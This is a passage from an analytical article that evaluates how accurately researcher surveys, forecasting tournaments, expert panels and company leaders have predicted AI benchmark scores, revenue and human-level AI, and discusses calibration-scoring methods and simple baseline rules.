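| Mathematics | 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Images, music and other | 7 | 2.0 | 3 |

AI did twice as many language tasks as the forecasts implied and less than a third as many game tasks. The total was right because these errors cancelled out, so it's poor evidence that the researchers understood how AI would develop. Levermore similarly thought AI had progressed faster than expected in text and code, and slower in games and robotics.

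The differences between fields are less certain than they look. Most of the language successes were not independent, because the same few language models could answer factual questions, write code and explain moves in a game. The researchers may have missed one development that appears several times on the list. The shortfall in games may be partly due to labs losing interest in them once language models became successful.

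By 2026 mathematics had moved from the bottom of the table to become the field where researchers had most underestimated progress. They did not underestimate robotics in the same way. The running robot arrived on time and the laundry-folding one is late, which is hard to explain if researchers underestimate AI in general. Todd found that almost everyone had been too pessimistic about the previous eighteen months, but he mostly checked forecasts about mathematics, programming and company revenue, which were the areas moving fastest.

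The later respondents also seem to have been slow to notice what AI could already do, since they gave late dates for simple Python programs. This makes it less likely that the 2016 respondents achieved their good total by following the field closely.

Respondents to the 2023 survey got the order of two tasks wrong. Grace and colleagues report that the median forecasts were 17 years for AI to install the electrical wiring in a new house and 27 years for it to solve a mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems. AI solved such a problem within three years, but no robot is known to have wired a house. A likely reason is that a computer can check a model's proof immediately, so the model can practise on millions of problems. A robot has to practise with real cables or in a simulation that may be wrong.

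In 1998, Moravec compared AI progress to a rising flood, with AI mastering theorem proving long before hand-eye coordination. His order was closer to right than that of the survey respondents, who seem to have ranked tasks partly by how hard people find them.

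## How well did forecasting tournaments and platforms predict AI progress?

Most of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts surveys had little practice at forecasting and nothing to gain by being right. Tournaments and platforms attract people who make many predictions, see how they scored and sometimes win money for accuracy. If the survey respondents missed so much because they were inexperienced or careless, these forecasters should have done better on AI.

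### The MATH and MMLU forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of AI performance on four *benchmarks*, standard sets of problems for comparing AI models. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that rewards accurate probabilities, and competed for $5,000 per benchmark. They predicted the best score any system would reach by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results.

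| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solving maths contest problems without multiple-choice options | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to postgraduate level | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classifying images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

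Each forecast was a probability distribution, so the size of a miss depends on where the result fell within it. If forecasters are calibrated, results are spread evenly across their percentiles, and only one in twenty lands above the 95th. The MATH and MMLU results both fell in the far upper tail.

The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google language model trained on extra mathematical text, which Google announced on the day the forecasts came due. If they had come due a day earlier, when the record was about 7%, the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. A single new model can raise a benchmark record sharply, which is a reason to give wide probability distributions.

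The forecasters' miss wasn't entirely due to that one day, though. They hadn't expected the best score on MATH to pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that surprisingly fast. He had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from the Samotsvety team, which gave roughly a 75% chance that the best score would still be below 50.3% in 2026.

Hypermind's software made the misses look somewhat worse by limiting how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that his MMLU forecast would have covered the result without the limit. He was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

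Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse. He had no recorded predictions to support this, but someone had told his group that the MATH benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

The next year's results changed Steinhardt's mind about experts. In July 2022 he published his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result (69.6%) fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. Metaculus did slightly better than he did. Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH but missed MMLU badly again. At one point their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%.

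He thinks experts may do better when they write down numbers than in casual conversation, and that better-informed experts may be more likely to volunteer forecasts. Two benchmarks are too few to tell. The experts also had the advantage of forecasting just after Minerva, when it was obvious that scores could jump.

Forecasts of next year's benchmark scores are also partly guesses about what laboratories have already built, and some people had private information about this. One participant in the Hypermind contest wrote that they had skipped the MMLU question because they had seen GPT-4's score many months before the model's release.

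### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). They made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade each other where they disagreed. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI outcomes:

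| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For a benchmark, this presumably means the chance of a score at least as high as the one reached. A calibrated group would sometimes be surprised by fast progress and sometimes by slow progress, so these percentages should average about 50% over many questions.

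Four is not many, but it is possible to work out how unlucky a calibrated group would have to be. If the questions were independent, the chance of an average of $\bar{p}$ or lower over $n$ questions would be

$$\frac{(n\bar{p})^n}{n!}$$

as long as $n\bar{p}$ is no more than 1. For the superforecasters this gives about one in a thousand, and for the experts about one in 25. The questions weren't really independent, because the same few language models drove progress on all of them, so both results are weaker evidence of bias than these odds suggest.

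The Olympiad question needs more careful interpretation than the benchmark questions, which had a fixed date and would have resolved whatever happened. The Olympiad question asked when AI would win gold, and it could be scored in 2025 only because AI had reached that standard by then. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, shows that scoring only events that have already happened makes even perfect forecasters look too cautious.

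Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of a hundred inventions a 10% chance of appearing by 2030, and by 2026 perhaps five have appeared. The other 95 can't count as a "no" until 2030, so someone who scores only the settled questions in 2026 will see just five events, all of which happened after the forecaster called them unlikely.

Lehmann found the same effect in 2,018 resolved questions from Metaculus. Only 35 had deadlines still in the future, but including them raised the frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points relative to the forecasts. One remedy is to leave such questions out. Without the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' average rises to 12.2% and the experts' to 30%. A calibrated group would do as badly as the superforecasters about once in 120 times, and as badly as the experts about once in eight. The superforecasters still look too pessimistic about AI progress,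 while the experts may just have been unlucky.

In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile forecast for MATH in 2024 was 55%, only slightly above Minerva's 2022 score. One of them later cited Steinhardt's results as a reason not to underestimate progress again. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the second stage, but the revised forecasts were still too low.

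### Experts, crowds and simple rules

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public. A typical score in that sample would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of tournament participants.

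Experts predicted AI progress better than superforecasters did, partly because they expected more of it. Climate experts also expected more progress than superforecasters did on climate technology, but this made their forecasts less accurate. They thought a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 in 2024, while superforecasters said $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. One explanation is that experts are optimistic about their own field, and optimistic forecasts happened to be more accurate for AI.

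Individual forecasters also did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would have done very badly on MATH, so this result is mostly about the other questions. A good overall score in the tournament therefore doesn't prove insight into AI.

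Combining participants' forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between participants did. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Weak evidence suggests that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

The institute had hoped to find out whether accurate short-run forecasters hold different views about the long run. So far they don't, as the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of the main risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Another batch of questions resolves in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

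### Benchmarks and other measures of progress on Metaculus

All four of the XPT's AI outcomes were test results. Metaculus ran a tournament for Open Philanthropy with a wider range of questions, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found the percentile at which each result fell in the Metaculus forecast. Overall, the results were spread evenly, as they would be for an unbiased forecaster. Separating the questions by type gave a different picture:

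| Type of question | Example | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a language test | Progress underestimated |
| Computing power | Total power of the 500 fastest supercomputers | Progress overestimated |
| Publications | Number of new papers in one area of machine learning | Progress overestimated |
| Economic indicators | Market value of technology companies | Slightly overestimated, possibly by chance |

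Errors in opposite directions had cancelled out, much as they did for language and games in the 2016 survey. Prieto warned against reading too much into the results, which might suggest that AI does better on tests and matters less in the real world than people expect. The fastest supercomputers mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a given six months depends a lot on conference deadlines. So someone could have overestimated supercomputer speeds and paper counts without being wrong about AI. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, or soon after.

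The forecasts were not very accurate. Prieto used a logarithmic score, which is higher when a forecast puts more probability near the true answer and zero when it spreads probability evenly over the allowed range. The tournament averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all comparable questions on Metaculus. About 30% of the forecasts scored worse than an even spread.

Accuracy did not depend on how many people answered a question, or on whether it resolved in less than a year or in about two years. The second result is mildly encouraging for longer forecasts, but most HLMI forecasts are for dates decades away.

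A much larger study from Tel Aviv University, published in 2026, covered about a million resolved questions on four platforms. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), events happened about as often as the platforms' probabilities implied, but some subjects had systematic errors. Forecasters overestimated the chance of technological events, as Avi Blizovsky (2026) reports in *מחקר מאוניברסיטת תל אביב*. This doesn't contradict the benchmark results, because "technology" covers much more than AI, and a company can easily miss a launch date in a year when its models beat every forecast of their test scores.

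### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

The LEAP expert panel has also underestimated the speed of AI progress, even though it started in June 2025, when three years of surprises since 2022 could have taught forecasters to expect faster progress. The table also includes superforecasters' revenue forecasts and a typical forecast of AI use, both reported by Todd.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
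|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, problems that might take a maths PhD student days | Experts: 75% by the end of 2030. Public: 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming problems | Experts: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Public: 3 hours | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
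| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The experts' largest miss was on FrontierMath. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the best score was 19% when the panel answered. The odds of solving a problem, $s/(1-s)$ for a score of $s$, are better than percentages for measuring how much faster progress was than the forecast, because scores tend to rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near 100%. The experts' median forecast had the odds rising from about 0.23 to 3 in a little over five years, doubling about every year and a half. The odds actually reached almost 16 in a little over a year, doubling about every two months.

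Todd says he made this mistake himself. He didn't fully appreciate that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. He also didn't know in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one.

The programming result is less impressive than it looks, since the set had only 15 problems and each was worth almost seven percentage points. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, or 33%. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out that this added only two problems to the three already solved. Even so, the experts had expected a score of 33% to take five years. Todd gives the best score at the end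 of 2025 as 53%, or eight problems.

The METR forecast went wrong before the survey closed. METR's 80% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that three days before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts had expected the horizon to a little more than double in eight months, but it doubled in under three weeks. As with Minerva, the jump came from a single model.

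Todd ranked superforecasters and the public lowest of the groups he compared, because they had underestimated progress most, and he ranked experts somewhat higher. His own forecasts for FrontierMath and programming were above average but still far too low. His forecast of a METR horizon of about 6 hours by the end of 2026 looked on track. He counted three of his formal forecasts as inside his intervals and two as much too slow.

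His comparison is useful because it checks several groups' forecasts against the same results, but he graded his own forecasts and chose the questions. He had also argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so a finding that AI beat expectations suits his case. The panel's misses on FrontierMath and METR don't depend on his judgement, since the panel recorded its forecasts before the results came in.

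### Forecasters who expected fast progress

Not everyone was too slow. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest began asking its readers and followers to forecast the coming year, and 421 people took part. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so they were far from typical. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
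|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

RE-Bench scores are relative to a human expert, who scores 1. OpenAI announced its o3 model before the survey closed, which raised some of the starting scores and made forecasting easier for later respondents. Still, two of the five medians were almost exact, and one was too high. The LEAP panel's forecasts show that such accuracy was not easy to achieve. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of that panel, predicted in August 2025 that FrontierMath would reach 32% by the end of 2026.

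Within the group, those who expected HLMI by 2030 did slightly worse than those who expected it later, though the difference was not statistically significant. The pattern that makes the overall result look like a success for people with short timelines is therefore absent within the group.

Part of the reason is that people who expect similar benchmark scores can disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI cites Lifland, who at the time expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. They differ less about how fast scores will rise than about whether high scores bring AGI much closer, so neither would have to change his date because of a 40% score on FrontierMath.

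### Company leaders' near-term claims

The clearest overestimates of AI progress came from people who gave deadlines of a year or less. In March 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In December 2024, Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. The blogger jessicata, who collects such predictions every year, marked Amodei's false and Musk's mostly false.

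Eight of the eleven predictions about 2025 on that list overestimated progress. One person expected a score of 75% on the Humanity's Last Exam benchmark by the end of the year, but the best model scored 37.2%. Another thought an AI agent would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. As jessicata notes, the sample is not representative, because people who make striking predictions about the next year usually expect the most progress. The list is good evidence that such people often overshoot, but it is little evidence about everyone else.

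Amodei's claim is hard to grade because it is ambiguous. Readers of the list argued over whether he meant 90% of all lines of code, of economically useful code, or of the code that large technology companies adopt. Counting all lines makes the claim almost meaningless, since a short program can generate millions of them. Jessicata preferred to count code that large companies had adopted, and by that measure the claim was probably still false in September 2025.

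Todd's finding that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic can be reconciled with this, because a claim can be false on its deadline and come true soon after. Todd suggests treating "in six months" as six to eighteen months. For example, one prediction on jessicata's list is Aidan McLau's, which gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof for one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, on 8 September 2026, a little over eight months after his deadline. Researchers surveyed in December 2024 had put such a solution almost thirty years away, so McLau's failed prediction was much closer than theirs.

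Musk's claim has held up less well. A year after his deadline, people still do many things better than AI. In 2025 he predicted that "digital superintelligence", which he defined as smarter than any human at anything, would arrive that year or "next year for sure", a deadline now less than a month away.

The largest claims can't be checked yet. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman expected AGI before Donald Trump's presidential term ends in January 2029. LEAP's experts were much more cautious. On average they gave a 23% chance that AI in 2030 would best fit a "rapid" scenario, in which it can outcompete any software engineer and develop new cures for cancer. They gave a 28% chance to a "slow" scenario, with few improvements on the AI of mid-2025. The panel will judge in 2030 which scenario fits best, but given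 AI's progress in mathematics, 28% already looks too high for the slow one.

### From benchmarks to the economy

Forecasters have underestimated one of AI's economic effects, the revenue of AI companies, as might be expected if they underestimate test scores. AI Digest's respondents predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The same respondents had been nearly right about FrontierMath.

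An out-of-date starting figure explains part of the error. The survey gave respondents a baseline of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold. The same growth from the correct baseline would have given about $22 billion, removing around two fifths of the error. The rest of the error arose because revenue grew almost fivefold in a year.

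LEAP's forecast of AI use at work had a similar problem. The median expert expected generative AI to assist 18% of American work hours by 2030. The panel had seen a baseline of 2% for late 2024, but a later version of the same research put it at about 4.1%. The forecast was a ninefold rise from the first baseline but only a little over fourfold from the revised one. If the experts were thinking in terms of growth, they would have given a higher number had they seen the revised baseline.

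Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. They deserve only modest credit, because predicting no change would also have been right.

A forecaster can be badly wrong about AI revenue and still be right about GDP. The $14 billion that AI Digest's respondents missed is about 0.05 per cent of the American economy. Customers can also pay for AI years before they reorganise their work to produce more with it. Benchmarks leave out much of that work. Epoch AI notes that even RE-Bench, which tests AI on research problems, uses neat tasks with quick feedback, whereas real research involves many tasks at once and millions of lines of code.

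The same respondents overestimated how much the public would worry. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. So not all of their errors came from underestimating AI. They were closest on benchmarks, where they could extrapolate from past scores, and further off on revenue and public opinion, where the data were poorer.

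The median LEAP expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. Musk, by contrast, had agreed with a post that said AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030.

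## What can a calibration test of human-level AI forecasts show?

No forecast of human-level AI has resolved yet, whereas forecasts of benchmark scores resolve every year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, published by the research organisation RAND in April 2026) gives this as the first reason why nobody knows how well calibrated the forecasters are. The review is right that an ordinary calibration test is impossible. But a forecast from 2012 or 2016 put some probability on years that have since passed, and a judge can score that part now.

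### Setting up the test

The judge has to write down what would count as human-level AI before looking at any forecasts, because otherwise it is too easy to pick a threshold that suits a favourite forecaster. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked respondents about machines that could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They called this HLMI too, although the bar is lower than in the AI Impacts surveys. A machine could do most professions without doing the ones that most people work in, and in hindsight Müller and Bostrom thought they should have explained which they meant by "most".

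Next, the judge collects forecasts by a rule that ignores how famous they are, such as taking every answer to a given survey. The sample still depends on whom the survey invited and who replied. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 65% of the people invited from AGI conferences replied, but only 10% of those invited from a Greek association of AI researchers did. The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 responses, and its median of 2040 matched the overall median. The medians for the other three groups were 2048, 2050 and 2050. The rule also has to include people who expect the event never to happen. In the same survey, 28 respondents said that the probability of HLMI would never reach 90%, and the published averages leave those answers out.

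The judge then turns each forecast into a curve over dates. With only two or three known points, a straight line between them is good enough for the early years. However, "10% by 2022" can mean different things. Müller and Bostrom report the year that the median respondent gave for a 10% chance, while AI Impacts reads the year off its average curve, and a minority who expect HLMI very soon can make that year earlier.

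The judge should also choose the cut-off date in advance. The calculations below use the end of 2026 and assume that HLMI does not arrive in the next few weeks.

### Scoring an event that has not happened

Suppose Dina gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, and Emil gave it 60%. If it does not arrive by then, Dina will have given the actual outcome a probability of 0.9 and Emil 0.4. The evidence would then favour Dina's forecast by 0.9 to 0.4, or 2.25 to 1. Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally credible should then give Dina's a probability of about 69%.

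In general, a forecaster with the curve $F$ earns

$$L = \begin{cases} 1-F(T) & \text{if the event has not happened by the end of year } T \\ F(t)-F(t-1) & \text{if it happens in year } t \end{cases}$$

Dina's lead could easily disappear. Suppose she had put 2% of her probability on 2028 and Emil had put 10% there. If human-level AI arrives in 2028, those figures replace the 0.9 and the 0.4, and Emil leads by 5 to 1. His earlier errors still count against him, because he had only 40% of his probability left at the end of 2026, compared with Dina's 90%. But he had put a quarter of his remaining probability on 2028, and Dina had put only a forty-fifth of hers there. The arrival therefore favours Emil by 11.25 to 1, which outweighs the 2.25 to 1 against him.

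Until the event happens, people who expect it later get a better score, whatever their reasons. Müller and Bostrom report a poll from AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, that asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, six said within ten years, fifty said more than fifty years and another fifty said never. The people who said "never" have a perfect score so far, but it will drop to zero if such a machine is ever built.

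### The surveys' early percentiles

Only two of the large surveys have reached their 10% points. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2022, and the average curve in the 2016 AI Impacts survey reached 10% at nine years, in 2025. The 2023 survey's 10% point is 2027, which is still a year away. For full automation of labor, the earliest 10% point in any survey by Grace and colleagues is 2036, so there is almost nothing to score yet.

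The table uses straight lines to estimate what each survey implied for the end of 2026. Older forecasts have had more time to go wrong, so the last column starts all of them at the end of 2023.

| Survey | 10% point | Chance of HLMI by the end of 2026 | Earned since the survey | Earned since the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 2022 | 19% | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 2025 | 11% | 0.89 | 0.96 |
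| AI Impacts, 2022 | 2029 | 6% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2027 | 7.5% | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The surveys hardly differ in the last column. Three years without HLMI favour the best survey over the worst by about 1.04 to 1. Two of the dates by which the surveys gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving have passed without it, which is also unsurprising.

Waiting longer may do little to show which forecast is better, even when forecasts differ widely. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those from North America expected it in 74. If we assume, for simplicity, that each group thought the chance was the same every year, the Asian group's forecast implies a 21% chance of HLMI within ten years and the North American group's implies 9%. Ten years without HLMI would therefore favour the North American group's forecast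 by only 1.15 to 1. Reaching 10 to 1 would take about 168 years without HLMI.

The arrival of HLMI would distinguish the groups' forecasts much faster. If it came in 2030, the Asian group would have given that year roughly twice as much probability as the North American group. Even this would be weak evidence, because both groups spread their probability over many decades.

### What counts as arrival

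So far the judge has ruled that human-level AI does not exist. But Chen and colleagues argue that it does, and a judge who accepts their definition has to score Dina and Emil on the opposite outcome. Emil then scores 0.6 and Dina 0.1, so he leads by 6 to 1 instead of trailing by 2.25 to 1. Changing the definition alone, with the same machines, shifts the odds by a factor of 13.5.

The same problem affects the real surveys on a smaller scale. AI will probably meet Müller and Bostrom's less demanding definition before it meets the AI Impacts one. Many professions involve physical work that robots can't yet do, so the natural judgment for 2026 is that AI hasn't reached human level. The judgment would be harder if only desk jobs counted. The LEAP panel's experts evidently think AGI is still to come even for non-physical work.

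Müller and Bostrom thought that a machine meeting their definition of HLMI would very likely be able to pass a classic Turing test. They were probably right, but language models have passed Turing's five-minute version without being able to do most jobs. Anyone who used the test as a stand-in for HLMI would have concluded too early that HLMI had arrived.

Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters may also have different stages in mind. A capability may first exist inside the company that developed it, then spread into products, and only later change the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. The earliest stage is hard to judge because people outside the company may not know what it has built until the company discloses it.

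These thresholds are easy to mix up. The RAND review's summary correctly describes the AI Impacts version of HLMI as machines outperforming people at every task, but a later chapter wrongly attributes Müller and Bostrom's wording about "most human professions" to the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and RAND's researchers directed and checked the work.

### Thousands of forecasts, one event

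The 2023 survey collected 1,714 forecasts of HLMI, but they all concern one event, which is too few for a calibration test. If forecasters are calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance should happen. Suppose a thousand of the respondents had each given HLMI a 10% chance by the end of 2027. HLMI will either arrive by then or not, so the observed frequency will be 0% or 100%, even if the group is perfectly calibrated.

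Forecasts of separate events provide more evidence than repeated forecasts of one event. Suppose Dina and Emil had forecast ten unrelated inventions, with Dina again giving each a 10% chance and Emil 60%. If none had appeared, the evidence would favor Dina by $2.25^{10}$, or about 3,300 to 1. For a single invention, the evidence favors her by only 2.25 to 1, even if a thousand people copy each forecast.

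Statisticians often describe this with an effective sample size. If any two of $n$ outcomes have the correlation $\rho$, their average is about as informative as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent outcomes. When everyone forecasts the same event, $\rho$ is 1 and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 1, however large $n$ is. Milestones do better, but not as well as their number suggests, because a single new language model can achieve several at once. With a correlation of only 0.2, the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey would be worth between four and five independent ones.

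Having many forecasters helps show what the field believes and averages out individual quirks, but it doesn't remove mistakes they have in common. Sarma and colleagues note that AI laboratories and forecasting communities share social networks and incentives, which can push their errors in the same direction.

This matters for the best-known judgement in their review. They rate several kinds of evidence about AGI by "robustness", and give the general shift towards earlier dates a "High" and specific dates a "Low". According to a note under the ratings, they measure how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurate it is, so "High" does not mean that the shift is probably correct. The signals' independence is also doubtful, because surveyed researchers, Metaculus users and people who model computing power all watched the same language models improve, and many read each other's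 forecasts. Their agreement is good evidence that opinion moved, but it is not several separate confirmations that AGI is closer.

The "Low" rating for specific dates is easier to defend, because no date has a track record. The review had to add a footnote about forecasters who had moved their dates later at the end of 2025. It mentions Kokotajlo, who had gone from about 2027 to about 2030, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who called AGI "a decade away". The review treats the difference between 2027 and 2030 as mattering little in practice.

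Forecasts can also affect the events they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, a forecast of progress in computer chips that the industry adopted as a plan. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast of early AGI could attract money that speeds AGI up, or frighten governments into slowing it down. If a forecast helped cause the outcome, its accuracy may reflect the forecaster's influence as much as their foresight.

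### Two simple rules

Scoring forecasters against each other can show who did better, but all of them may have done worse than someone who knew nothing about AI. A judge therefore also needs to compare their forecasts with those of a simple rule.

One such rule assumes that human-level AI has the same unknown chance of arriving every year, and estimates that chance from the record so far. If every possible yearly chance was equally plausible when AI research began in 1956, then after $n$ years without success, the probability of success within the next $m$ years is

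$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

In 2016, after sixty years of failure, the rule gave a $9/70$ chance, or 13%, of human-level AI within the next nine years. The surveyed researchers gave 10%. The other rule always puts human-level AI twenty years away, as many real forecasters have seemed to. If twenty years is the median wait and the yearly chance is constant, the chance within nine years is 27%.

| Survey | Period | Survey's forecast | Rule based on the record | "Twenty years away" |
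|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 10 years to 2022 | 10% | 15% | 29% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 9 years to 2025 | 10% | 13% | 27% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 4 years to 2027 | 10% | 6% | 13% |

For the two periods that have ended, the researchers beat both rules, but not by much. The 2016 survey gave a 0.90 probability that human-level AI would not arrive, compared with 0.87 for the rule based on the record and 0.73 for "twenty years away". The record-based rule is sensitive to its starting assumption, which gives human-level AI an absurd 50% chance of arriving in the first year. A more sceptical assumption would lower all of the rule's probabilities of arrival and could put it ahead of the researchers.

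"Twenty years away" would score differently if it came with less uncertainty. A forecaster who was sure that AI would arrive between 18 and 22 years after 2016 would have given no chance to the first nine years and earned the full score of 1 by 2025. If that forecaster repeats the prediction every year with the same confidence, the older predictions will eventually fail one after another, until a few happen to fall near the true date. Scoring only one year's prediction would miss this, so a judge should follow the forecaster's predictions over time.

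The researchers' forecasts and those from the record-based rule differ much more for the middle of the century. In 2023 the rule gave a median date of 2091, 68 years away, while the researchers gave 2047. With their earlier date, the researchers were claiming to know something about AI that the record doesn't show. Testing that claim will be slow. The rule gives HLMI a 26% chance of arriving by 2047, and the researchers give it 50%. If HLMI hasn't arrived by then, the evidence will favour the rule by only 0.74 to 0.50, or about 1.5 to 1.

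### Long-range forecasts in other fields

Human-level AI can supply only one outcome, so the obvious alternative is to look at how well people have made other long-range forecasts. Open Philanthropy did this in 2019 for its own grant-making and found the record hard to learn from. Past forecasters were vague and rarely gave probabilities, which are needed to judge calibration. Someone who is right half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence but badly overconfident if they claimed 90%. Few studies had a simple rule to compare the forecasts with, and forecasters often had little reason to try hard because nobody planned to check their answers.

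One of the review's examples is a 1964 forecast that automation would advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". According to the review, it is unclear whether a machine would count if it did well only on IQ tests, or if it beat people at chess.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political experts avoided most of these problems, because he asked precise questions about the next one to 25 years and collected probabilities. Open Philanthropy found that accuracy fell less over longer periods than people suggest when they cite the study, as they often do, as proof that experts do no better than chance beyond five years. It also found that very few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock published his results in 2005. His later tournaments mostly covered the next one to six months.

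Success rates vary widely across studies of technology forecasts. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), commissioned by Open Philanthropy, checked forecasts of ten years or more on technology, population, the economy and other subjects. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) asked ten senior US Army scientists to judge predictions from the 1990s about warfare in 2020. They also summarise earlier work, including Richard Albright's study of predictions from 1967, Rick Parente and Janet Anderson-Parente's study on mental health care, and *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye 2013).

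| Study | Forecasts | What counted as a success | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye | Technology, 11 years or more ahead | Happened close to the predicted date | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts on six subjects, 10 years or more ahead | Happened close to the predicted date | 35% (technology: 37%) |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies by 2020 | Existed somewhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
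| Albright | Technology in 2000 | Judged correct | About 80% for computing and communications, under 50% for the rest |
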